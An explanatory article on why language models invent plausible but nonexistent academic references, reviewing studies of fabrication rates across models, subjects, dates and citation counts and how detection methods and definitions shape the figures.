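# Why language models invent plausible references, and how well the inventions are detected

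## What an invented reference is and how a model comes to write one

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people routinely ask them for sources, such as readings for an essay, a citation for a sentence in a draft, or a precedent for a court filing. The reply tends to look like a competent bibliography, but it may contain *invented references*, which are references to works that do not exist. Research papers also call them ghost, phantom, fabricated or hallucinated citations. "Hallucination" is the field's general word for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.

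### One token at a time

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a token averages about three quarters of an English word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reference of thirty words therefore takes forty or more steps. An initial is likely after a surname and a comma, an opening bracket after the last author, and a year after the bracket. No step includes checking a catalogue to see whether the work exists.

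The probabilities come from training. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus that includes many reference lists. *Post-training* then uses examples, human preferences or rewards to shape how the model answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, rather than a searchable copy of the corpus. A model that writes from its weights alone is *answering from memory*. Many products now add *retrieval augmentation*, in which a search engine or database supplies documents that the model can draw on as it writes. Sharpton and colleagues treat such tools as normal in today's assistants, and warn that they shift the problem of checking without solving it.

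Prediction of this kind works much better for the form of a reference than for its contents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, separate patterns that recur throughout the corpus, such as spelling and grammar, from one-off details that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a program trained on labelled photographs of pets, which can learn to tell cats from dogs but cannot learn to tell an animal's birthday from its photograph, however many pictures it sees. A bibliography contains both kinds of content. A model can learn that a year follows the authors' names because countless references show it, but if it has not retained the fact that a particular article begins on page 415, it cannot work it out.

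A model can easily give a reference a date in a requested range, whether or not the paper exists. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models, without search, to answer each of 144 academic questions with a paragraph that included references. In a second round, they also required every reference to fall within a set range of recent years. At most 2.6% of references fell outside that range, but the share that a program could match to a real work dropped from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o.

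Citation style seems to matter just as little. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open-weight models for references in eight styles, from APA to Vancouver. The error rate in each field differed by at most four percentage points between styles. This was a weak test, though, because every answer had to fill the same five-field template whatever style the prompt named.

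A wrong answer can look just like a right one to a reader. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's explanation. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT offered a title about boosting and online algorithms, DeepSeek one about algebraic methods in interactive machine learning, and Llama one about learning and playing games. The answers also differed on the university and the year. All three titles were wrong, though each would suit a theorist of machine learning.

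### A paper on "RFM and CLV"

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that ranks customers by how recently and how often they buy and how much they spend. The model returned a reference to an article that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (CLV is customer lifetime value). It attributed the article to Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, and gave the source as the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10.

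Most of its parts have a real counterpart, though. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are marketing scholars who published a paper together in 2007, with Vijay Mahajan as third author, on form and function in product design. GPT-4.1 kept the two surnames in order, gave both men the wrong initial and replaced Mahajan with two other people. The journal is real. The invented title matches that of a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", word for word through "Using", then becomes more generic. The volume and page numbers are plausible too. The real journal had reached volume 9 in 2008, so volume 12 in 2010 is about right, and an article that opens the first issue of a volume would start on page 1.

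Niimi thinks several genuine entries merged into one. The only evidence is that the pieces resemble those entries, since nobody has traced where each piece came from inside GPT-4.1, but the explanation fits how the model generates text. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the same account in general terms in *GHOSTCITE*, where they say that author names, venues and technical words that often occur together in a field are all likely tokens, and the model strings them into a reference. Each piece of the RFM reference is a reasonable continuation of the pieces before it, but these four people did not write this article. A marketing scholar who recognised two of the surnames, the journal and half the title might well have accepted it as real.

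### Invented, corrupted, unsupported

People often use the same name for two other faults. In a *corrupted reference*, the work is real but at least one detail is wrong, such as the authors, the year, the journal or the DOI (a permanent identifier that leads to the work online). In an *unsupported citation*, the source is real and its details may be correct, but it does not support the claim it is cited for.

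GPT-4.1 also gave Niimi a corrupted reference. The title and first author were those of a real paper, "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", by Xuezhe Ma and seven others. After Ma, the model listed three people who had no part in the work and a "He, Y.", who shares a surname with the real co-author Junxian He. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly found this pattern of a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. They also found real titles with another paper's identifier. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

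A catalogue search can expose an invented reference. A corrupted reference may pass that search, and only a field-by-field comparison with the record will reveal it. Detecting an unsupported citation requires reading the source. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which deals with computing dissertations, grades the faults in much the same way, with corrupted details on the second of three levels and real papers that do not support the claim on the third.

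An invented reference can be hard to tell from a corrupted one, most often when the title is wrong. If only the title of a genuine reference has been altered, a checker that searches by title will report that no such work exists, while one that follows the DOI will find it. A single reference can also have several faults. Ansari sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as references with some details altered. All 100 combined a main fault with secondary ones, according to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

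### Ten references, seven error rates

The numbers depend heavily on the definitions used. In a hypothetical example, a model writes an essay with ten references, each with five fields: authors, title, year, journal and DOI. Two of the references are invented, and all five of their fields count as wrong. Three are corrupted: one has false co-authors, one has the wrong year, and one has the wrong journal and a dead DOI. One is accurate in every detail but is to a study of mice, cited in support of a claim about people, and the other four are sound.

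| What counts as an error | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | 2 of 10 references | 20% |
| The work does not exist, or its DOI leads nowhere | 3 of 10 references | 30% |
| Any detail is wrong | 5 of 10 references | 50% |
| Any detail is wrong, or the source does not support the claim | 6 of 10 references | 60% |
| A wrong field, in any reference | 14 of 50 fields | 28% |
| A wrong field, in references to real works | 4 of 40 fields | 10% |
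| An essay with at least one invented reference | 1 of 1 essay | 100% |

If the essay is one of twenty, each with ten references, and the other nineteen have no invented references, then 5% of the essays contain an invented reference, but only 1% of the references are invented. Refusals also change the figures. If the user had asked for twelve references and the model had declined to supply two of them, which is called *abstention*, the two inventions would be 17% of the references requested and still 20% of the references written.

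Published studies differ in these ways. *CiteAudit* (2026) created all 2,500 "hallucinated" references in its test set by altering the titles, authors or other details of real ones. Xu and colleagues judge references by title alone, so they count one with a correct title and a false list of authors as valid. Error rates from the two studies therefore cannot be compared.

Whether a study scores individual fields or whole references matters nearly as much. Among 7,581 references that led to a real paper through a working identifier, Topaz and colleagues found the journal correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%. The author list was correct in 51.7% of those they could score for authorship, where a single false co-author made the list wrong. Only 48.3% of the references were right in every field. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested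 three models that did have web search and found 83.6% of fields correct, but only 50.9% of entries correct in every field. If errors were scattered at random across the eight or nine fields in each entry, fewer than a quarter of the entries would have been fully correct, so the errors must cluster in the same entries.

The error rate is also higher when counted by paper instead of by reference. Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 published papers and confirmed that 739 were invalid. That is about three in every 10,000 references, but they appeared in 604 papers, or just over one in a hundred.

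### Wrong references before language models

People also write faulty references. In 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* used misprints to estimate how many scientists consult the papers they cite. If one author gets a digit of a four-digit page number wrong, the chance that a second author independently makes the same mistake is about one in 10,000, so repeated misprints suggest copying. Among about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper, 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. At least 151 authors had therefore copied the reference from someone else's list.

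Dividing 45 by 196 gives a first estimate, 23%, of the share of citers who went to the original. Their fuller model supposes that each citer consults the original with probability R and otherwise copies an existing citation, and that either way a new misprint creeps in with some small probability. If N is the number of citations, T the number of misprinted ones and D the number of distinct misprints, this leads to

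R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D),

which comes to 22%. With the same method on twelve papers, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, obtained values between 11% and 58%, and concluded that scientists copy about 70 to 90% of their citations from other reference lists. Critics objected that a person may copy a reference and still read the paper. The two engineers grant that they cannot strictly prove otherwise. The misprints are good evidence of copying; that the copiers had not read the paper is an inference from it. For anyone counting errors the copying is enough. A program that compared volume, page and year with a database would have faulted 4.6% of the citations of this one paper, twenty years before ChatGPT.

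Authors also cited works that did not exist. The publisher Elsevier illustrated its reference format with a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article", by "Van der Geer" and others. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found nearly 400 citations of it in the Web of Science, a large citation index. Almost 90% of these were in conference proceedings, many of which had author templates containing the sample reference. The most likely explanation is that authors typed their own papers over the template and forgot to delete the sample.

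A reference that matches no record may be a model's invention, a copied misprint, a leftover from a template, or a genuine work that the database lacks, so unmatched references can't all be counted as inventions.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Anyone who screens references, by hand or with a program, needs to know how far to trust a flag. *Recall* is the share of faulty references that the check flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged references that are faulty. A *false positive* is a sound reference that the check flags, and the *base rate* is the share of faulty references in the material. As an example, we can run an imaginary checker on two collections. It catches 90% of faulty references and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones.

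| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| References | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty (base rate) | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| Faulty and flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Sound but flagged (false positives) | 450 | 495 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

The checker is the same in both columns. In collection B faulty references are rarer, so most of what it flags is genuine.

A checker's precision and recall can also differ on the same set of references. Zhao and colleagues compared their program's labels with human judgement on 100 references. The program labelled 33 as fabricated, and 29 of those were, a precision of 88%. But the human checkers found 45 fabrications in the sample, so the recall for that label was 64%. The program had labelled most of the ones it missed "unresolved".

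Invented references are very rare in published papers. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and a manual check confirmed 739 of those flags, a precision of 29%. Even if all the remaining flags were false positives, the program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand valid references. Sorting the flags still took sixteen people about a month.

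## How often models invent references when they answer from memory

Published rates of invented references for models working without search range from about 10% to more than 98%. The most frequently quoted figures are the oldest. Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 43% of GPT-3.5's references to real works, and 24% of GPT-4's, contained substantive errors. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites a rate of 47% for medical text, from Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023). Chelli and colleagues (2024), who asked for the references of medical systematic reviews, measured 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard, Google's chatbot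 at the time. Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked several models about US court cases, so their error rates mostly concern wrong answers about cases and are not directly comparable. The developers have since replaced all of these models.

### Rates by model

Xu and colleagues ran a far larger test, asking thirteen models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for references in forty fields of computer science. Each prompt named a field and one representative paper from it, and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references in a fixed machine-readable format. This produced 331,809 usable references. A program searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the open web, and passed the reference if it found a title at least 90% similar. Of these references, 50.3% failed. The team checked 400 of the failures by hand and agreed with the program on 392. Most of the other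 eight were either not papers or were items that databases index poorly. The team also checked 400 passes, and all were genuine.

Half of the runs had both online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The headline rates, from 14.2% to 94.9%, combine these runs with the ones from memory, but the paper's appendix lists the two groups separately.

| Model | Invalid references, without search | Invalid references, all runs |
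|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.7% | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 42.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 50.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (21B) | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95.3% | 94.9% |

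A model's general ability poorly predicts its place in this ranking. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were their developers' leading models in the summer of 2025, but both did much worse than DeepSeek-V3.1. Some of the highest rates came from small or specialised models that few people would use to find references, such as UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model built to operate computer screens.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared ten commercially available models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, on 101 topics in four disciplines. Of the 69,557 references the models gave, 41.7% did not match a record in any of three databases closely enough. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for the newer GPT-5-mini, the lowest of the ten models. Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, the highest.

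Larger size helped more consistently. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of invented references was 33.5%, against 49.4% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5-mini's rate was half that of GPT-5-nano. Topaz and colleagues saw the same pattern in biomedicine. For every developer with models of several sizes in their test, the smallest model supplied the fewest references that led to a real paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied such references in 13.1% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.6%.

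### Rates by subject

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the average rate of invented references across all thirteen models ranged from 28.8% in computation and language to 80.2% in digital libraries, the field that studies online catalogues and archives. Models with low overall rates could still have high rates in particular fields. Claude Sonnet 4 invented about 22% of its references overall but 97.2% in digital libraries, where GPT-5 invented 93.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the category "other computer science".

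The choice of representative paper probably accounts for some of this spread. Every prompt asked for works related to that paper, so a famous example made the task easier than an obscure one. In computer graphics, the real title that models gave most often was "NeRF", one of the best-known papers of the past decade. In networking, it was a specialised paper on traffic engineering for satellites, which the models seem to have copied from the prompt. When Xu and colleagues examined Grok 4 Fast's rate of 100% in artificial intelligence, they found that it had pieced together most of its titles from the example in the prompt. The averages for the forty fields therefore also depend on the example chosen for each prompt.

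Naser used about 25 topics in each discipline, so the comparison depends less on any one topic. The rate was 26.6% in natural language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Research on language had the lowest rate in both studies. Naser attributes the order of the disciplines to how much of each literature is freely available online, and so likely to be in the training data.

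Comparing topics within a single discipline removes some of the differences in publishing habits. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for six literature reviews, each of about 2,000 words with at least 20 references. The reviews covered three mental health conditions that differ in how much researchers have written about them, with a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments for each. The researchers searched for all 176 references by hand and called one fabricated only after checking the contents of the journal issue.

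| Condition | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The gap between depression and the two less familiar conditions is large. The effect of specialisation is less clear, since it runs in opposite directions for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. The result for each combination of condition and specialisation also comes from a single reply. The significance tests treat the references as independent trials, which 24 references written in one reply are not, and a second run might have changed the smaller differences considerably.

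Errors in references to real works followed a similar pattern. GPT-4o made no errors in 64% of these references for depression, 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. In the general review of body dysmorphic disorder, only 3 of the 21 references to real works were fully correct.

### Rates by date, and an average that does not fit

References with recent dates are much more likely to be invented. Among the references that Xu and colleagues collected, the invalid share rose with the stated year of publication, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. The 2025 figure is unsurprising because all thirteen models came out by September 2025 and developers stop collecting training data some time before release, so their training data can include very few papers from that year. This does not explain the rise over earlier years. The stated year is the one the model wrote,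 and an invented work has no true date, so these figures show how far to trust a reference that carries a given year but do not directly measure how well a model recalls papers published that year.

Naser compared two requests, one for the most significant recent advances, from 2020 to 2025, and one for the most important and influential papers on the topic. The rate was 74.1% for the recent papers and 55.0% for the "seminal" ones. All ten models did worse on recent papers, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

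These two rates cannot cover all the references, because the overall rate would then fall between 55.0% and 74.1%, and Naser's is 41.7%. The difference probably comes from another type of prompt, described in the paper's appendix, which gave the model a list of candidate papers and told it to pick five. If those papers were real, as they appear to have been, nearly all references copied from the lists would match a record, which would lower the overall rate without affecting the rates for recent and seminal requests.

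A rough calculation supports this. Naser collected 1,515 responses from each model. Putting 101 topics to a model three times makes 303 responses, so the total is five sets of 303. The recent requests, the seminal requests and a control condition without references take one set each, which leaves two for the lists. Requests from memory asked for at least eight papers and list requests for five. If the models had supplied exactly those numbers, about 62% of all references would have come from memory. With recent and seminal requests in equal proportion, the rate from memory would average 64.6%, and the overall rate would be

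0.62 × 64.6% ≈ 40%,

which is close to the reported 41.7%. One number fits less well. Naser reports a chi-squared statistic of 917.6 for the difference between the two framings. This statistic grows with the number of references compared, and the value is only about half of what a gap of 19 points would give over so many references. The comparison may rest on a subset of them.

If this reconstruction is right, the rates by model also understate how often models invent references from memory, some more than others. GPT-5-mini wrote only 3,555 references, while every model from outside OpenAI wrote at least 6,800. Picking five papers for every list prompt would alone account for 3,030 references. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the model to cite only when it is confident, but the lists could also be a large part of why GPT-5-mini ranks first.

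### Errors by field and by place in the list

Chen and colleagues studied which parts of a reference models get wrong. They asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 topics in computer science. They compared every field of the resulting 108,000 references with the OpenAlex catalogue, then had another model with web access re-examine the doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed a sample of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them. The table shows the share of correct entries for two of the models.

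| Field | Qwen2.5-32B, 5 requested | Qwen2.5-32B, 15 requested | Mistral Small 24B, 5 requested | Mistral Small 24B, 15 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16.0% | 13.1% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| Title | 45.8% | 40.2% | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| Year | 43.0% | 40.6% | 45.5% | 33.6% |
| Venue | 39.8% | 38.6% | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| DOI | 54.9% | 53.5% | 32.6% | 20.4% |
| Whole reference | 10.5% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 1.9% |

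All nine models were least accurate on authors at every list length. When the models were asked for 15 references, none got more than 13.3% of the author lists right, and the share of references that were entirely correct ranged from 0.4% to 8.0%. The lowest share came from a model distilled to imitate another model's reasoning. These shares are far below those Topaz and colleagues found for journals and years, mainly because Chen and colleagues also scored the invented references.

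Other studies rank the fields differently. Rao and Callison-Burch, summarising earlier work on references to real papers, report that the title is the most reliable field and the DOI the least. Linardon and colleagues also found that the DOI was wrong most often, in 38% of the real references that had one, compared with 15% for the author list.

The DOI scores in the table may overstate the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B apparently got the DOI right more often than the title, which is strange because a DOI is a string of arbitrary characters. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model memorised an unusual number of identifiers. But their lookup starts with the DOI whenever the reference has one, and it could mark the DOI correct if it leads to any record at all. Made-up DOIs often lead to real records. Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to invented references in the mental health reviews,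 21 led to unrelated articles.

Error rates also vary with a reference's place in the list. Chen and colleagues found noticeably fewer errors in the first two references of an answer, a sharp rise at the third and roughly level rates after that. They think a model uses up its most reliable memories early. This pattern may also explain why Chen and colleagues saw accuracy fall as lists grew from 5 to 15, while Xu and colleagues saw no consistent change between lists of 10, 20 and 30. Two good references make up 40% of a list of five, but 20% of a list of ten and 7% of a list of thirty, so most of their effect on overall accuracy is gone before the longer lists begin. The pattern cannot fully explain the fall, however, because Mistral's title accuracy dropped from 42.5% with ten references to 34.1% with fifteen, more than two places could account for even if the model always got both right.

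### Why the same model gets different rates

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick appear in three of the studies, with very different results.

| What counts as a failure | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: no similar title found (runs without search) | 14.7% | 44.2% |
| Naser: match score below 80 | 28.9% | 33.5% |
| Naser: match score below 65 | 14.0% | 11.8% |
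| Topaz and colleagues: no real title with a working identifier | 54.6% | 63.5% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the matching rule. Naser gave each reference up to 60 points for the words its title shares with the closest record, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and called anything below 80 hallucinated. Suppose a paper's title has twelve different words, five of them in a subtitle, and the model omits the subtitle. The title then earns 7/12 of 60 points, or 35. If the authors and year are correct, the total is 75, so a genuine reference that most readers would accept counts as hallucinated.

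References in that range, with scores from 65 to 79, made up 58.3% of those that Naser classed as hallucinated. When another model searched the web for 75 of them, it found 71 to be real. Moving the threshold from 80 to 65 lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4% and changes the ranking of the models. Llama 4 Maverick moves from fourth place to second, GPT-5-nano from second to fifth and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last. The lower rate is the better estimate of how often models invent references in the strict sense, although it still includes whatever they copied from the lists.

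The tasks differ as well. Topaz and colleagues gave each model a passage from a biomedical paper with one reference removed and asked for the missing one. That is harder than naming some papers in a field, because the model cannot just name the most famous works. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was to a work that does not exist, so there was no correct answer to recover. Adjusting for the mix of passages did not materially change the rates, though. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a similar test on machine-learning papers, in which between 64% and 68% of the suggestions from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were real papers.

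Most of the prompts also push a model to fill a quota. Xu and colleagues told the models to supply exactly the number of references requested, never to return an empty list, and not to apologize. A model that remembers six relevant papers must then invent four to complete a list of ten. Xu and colleagues present their rates as a controlled baseline for comparing models and warn against reading them as estimates of rates in ordinary use. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight.

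The required format can distort the results in another way. Xu and colleagues could read only 48.8% of UI-TARS's outputs and 62.9% of Hunyuan's, and they left the rest out of the error rates. A template of authors, title, venue and year also leaves no room for a model to say that it is unsure about an entry. Naser avoided that problem by letting models answer in ordinary text, but a program then has to extract the references. Any title the program cuts short will score badly.

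None of these studies shows how often models invent references when they aren't asked for any. Naser concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, because 3,030 responses to prompts without such a request contained none. But those prompts told the models not to cite anything, so the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

Allowing models to decline does not help much if they seldom do. Topaz and colleagues counted refusals separately and found that 24 of their 26 models declined fewer than 3% of requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1%, both explaining that they could not supply reliable details. Opus 4.8 invented references in 10.2% of all requests, the lowest rate in the study, but in 21.3% of the requests it answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, invented a reference in 13.0% of its responses. Opus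 4.8 is therefore the better choice for a user who would rather have no reference than a false one, but a reference it does supply is more likely to be invented than one from Sonnet 4.5.

### Models released in 2026

The most recent rates also come from Topaz and colleagues, who tested 26 models without search in April and July 2026. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026. Across all of them, 55.4% of responses contained an invented reference and 14.9% contained a reference that was correct in every field. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained an invented reference and 31.8% contained a fully correct one. The newer models did clearly better, though some of the improvement may come from training data that includes more of the relevant papers.

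The best models now cite a real paper about three times out of four. GPT-5.5 gave a real title with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses and Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.6%. GPT-5.5 got every field of the reference right in 48.1% of responses and Opus 4.6 in 54.6%, the highest rate of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited real papers almost as often, in 76.6% of responses, but got every field right in only 19.9%, because it usually got the co-authors wrong.

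None of these studies tested the leading models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4), so there is no comparable rate for them. Developers publish their own hallucination rates, but these usually measure something other than invented references. OpenAI tested GPT-5 and several other models on three tests of general factual accuracy with browsing disabled, and 19 of the 21 rates in its chart are below 10%. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for references without search, they measured a rate of 42.5%, so a low rate on general facts is weak evidence of a low rate on references. OpenAI also has an internal hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the model's system card, the technical document published with it, does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its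 evaluations.

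## Why well-known works are recalled and obscure ones are made up

A landmark paper may appear in a model's training data thousands of times, in reference lists, lecture notes, blog posts and forum threads, while an obscure one may appear a few times or never. Each repetition raises the probability that the model will produce that exact sequence of names, title and numbers. With few repetitions, the general pattern of references in the field influences each token more than the particular reference does, and the model writes a typical reference instead. On this account, accurate recall and invention come from the same process, and the number of repetitions largely determines which one happens. This would also explain why models do worse on recent papers and thinly covered fields.

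Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually cannot count how often a paper is referenced in it. They instead use a stand-in, such as the paper's citation count.

### Citation counts and accuracy in GPT-4.1

Niimi tested the idea on 100 references from GPT-4.1, the model that wrote the "RFM and CLV" reference. Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, told it to leave a field blank if it was unsure, and looked up every reference in Google Scholar by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing.

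For the real papers, Niimi measured how closely the model's version of the record resembled the true one. A separate program turned each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of the two lists gave a score, with 1 for a perfect match. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations),

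so each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.20. Niimi concluded that GPT-4.1 reproduces papers almost word for word once they have more than about 1,000 citations.

The trend is strong, but the threshold is doubtful. At 1,000 citations the line gives a similarity of 0.74, which is lower than the 0.80 that the "Mega" reference scored with its invented co-authors. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analysed the same 100 references further and put the threshold at 1,248 citations. That is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the cluster of near-perfect records, so it is evidence that a paper with 1,248 citations can come out right, but not that papers with more citations reliably do. The same study lists four faulty records of papers with between 2,613 and 19,612 citations.

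The evidence is also thin, covering only one model, one discipline and 100 references. The correlation uses 81 of those references and excludes all the wholly invented ones, because they have no true record to be compared with. It therefore shows how accurately GPT-4.1 reproduces real papers, and only indirectly why it makes others up.

A second comparison did include the inventions. Niimi scored each of the 100 references 0, 1 or 2 and split them at the median of 818 citations. The more-cited group averaged 1.245 and the less-cited group 0.725. But a work that does not exist has no citations, and these averages are only possible if at least 14 of the 17 inventions went into the less-cited group, where their scores of 0 lowered the average. If all 17 did, the real papers in that group averaged 1.09, and leaving out the inventions shrinks the gap between the groups from 0.52 to 0.16. Only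 12 of the 49 references in the more-cited group would then be fully correct, which is another reason to doubt word-for-word recall above 1,000 citations.

### Which details the model gets right first

The 68 partly correct references show that a model can retain some of a record and lose the rest. Niimi checked seven fields in each and found that the number of correct fields rose with the paper's citation count. Accuracy for titles and first authors improved steadily from fairly low counts. Co-author lists and journal names were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations and improved only above that. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Rao and Callison-Burch also describe these numbers as error-prone in every model that earlier studies tested.

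Niimi's explanation is that some fields of a reference appear more often than others. Lectures, blog posts and the body text of papers mention a title or a first author, while full author lists, volumes and page numbers seldom appear outside reference lists. A paper with 1,000 citations may have far more than 1,000 mentions of its title on the web, but fewer complete records.

The year was the only field whose accuracy did not correlate with citation count. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 does not recall the year of a particular paper and instead picks one that suits the topic. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which called for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four faulty records that Niimi prints are dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, models seldom got the year of a real paper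 wrong.

Models often get author lists wrong, partly because each name is another chance for error. Suppose a paper has five authors and the model recalls each name correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and it is lower for longer lists.

| Chance of recalling each name | 1 author | 3 authors | 5 authors | 8 authors | 12 authors |
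|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% | 28% |
| 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% | 78% | 69% |

In the biomedical test, 51.7% of author lists were correct. If every paper had five authors, a model would reach that score by getting 88% of the names right, so a model can score low on whole lists and still recall individual names well.

Real errors are not independent, though, because the model chooses each name based on the names before it. After one wrong co-author, the text no longer matches the real paper and the next name is more likely to be wrong too, as in the "Mega" reference. This concentrates the mistakes in fewer lists. If five names were always all right or all wrong, the whole list would be right 90% of the time instead of 59%, and the true figure is probably somewhere between. For the most famous papers, the chance of getting each name right must be close to 1. "An Image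 is Worth 16x16 Words", which introduced the vision transformer, has 12 authors and more than 75,000 citations, and GPT-4.1 reproduced all 12 names.

### When similar papers merge

Some other errors in famous references occur when a model combines details from real papers. Asked about generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images, GPT-4.1 returned "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Communications of the ACM*, 2023. Goodfellow's group published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. The model combined the title of the first with the journal of the second. The subtitle matches that of a well-known 2013 survey of representation learning by Yoshua Bengio, one of Goodfellow's co-authors, and two others.

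Niimi calls this interference. The 2020 article has 19,612 citations, so lack of repetition cannot be the problem. Several often-repeated records begin in almost the same way, and the model probably merged them, as it seems to have done in the RFM reference. Niimi compares this, only as an analogy, to Hopfield networks, simple models of memory in which two similar stored patterns can blend into a third that was never stored.

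### A test on 38 models

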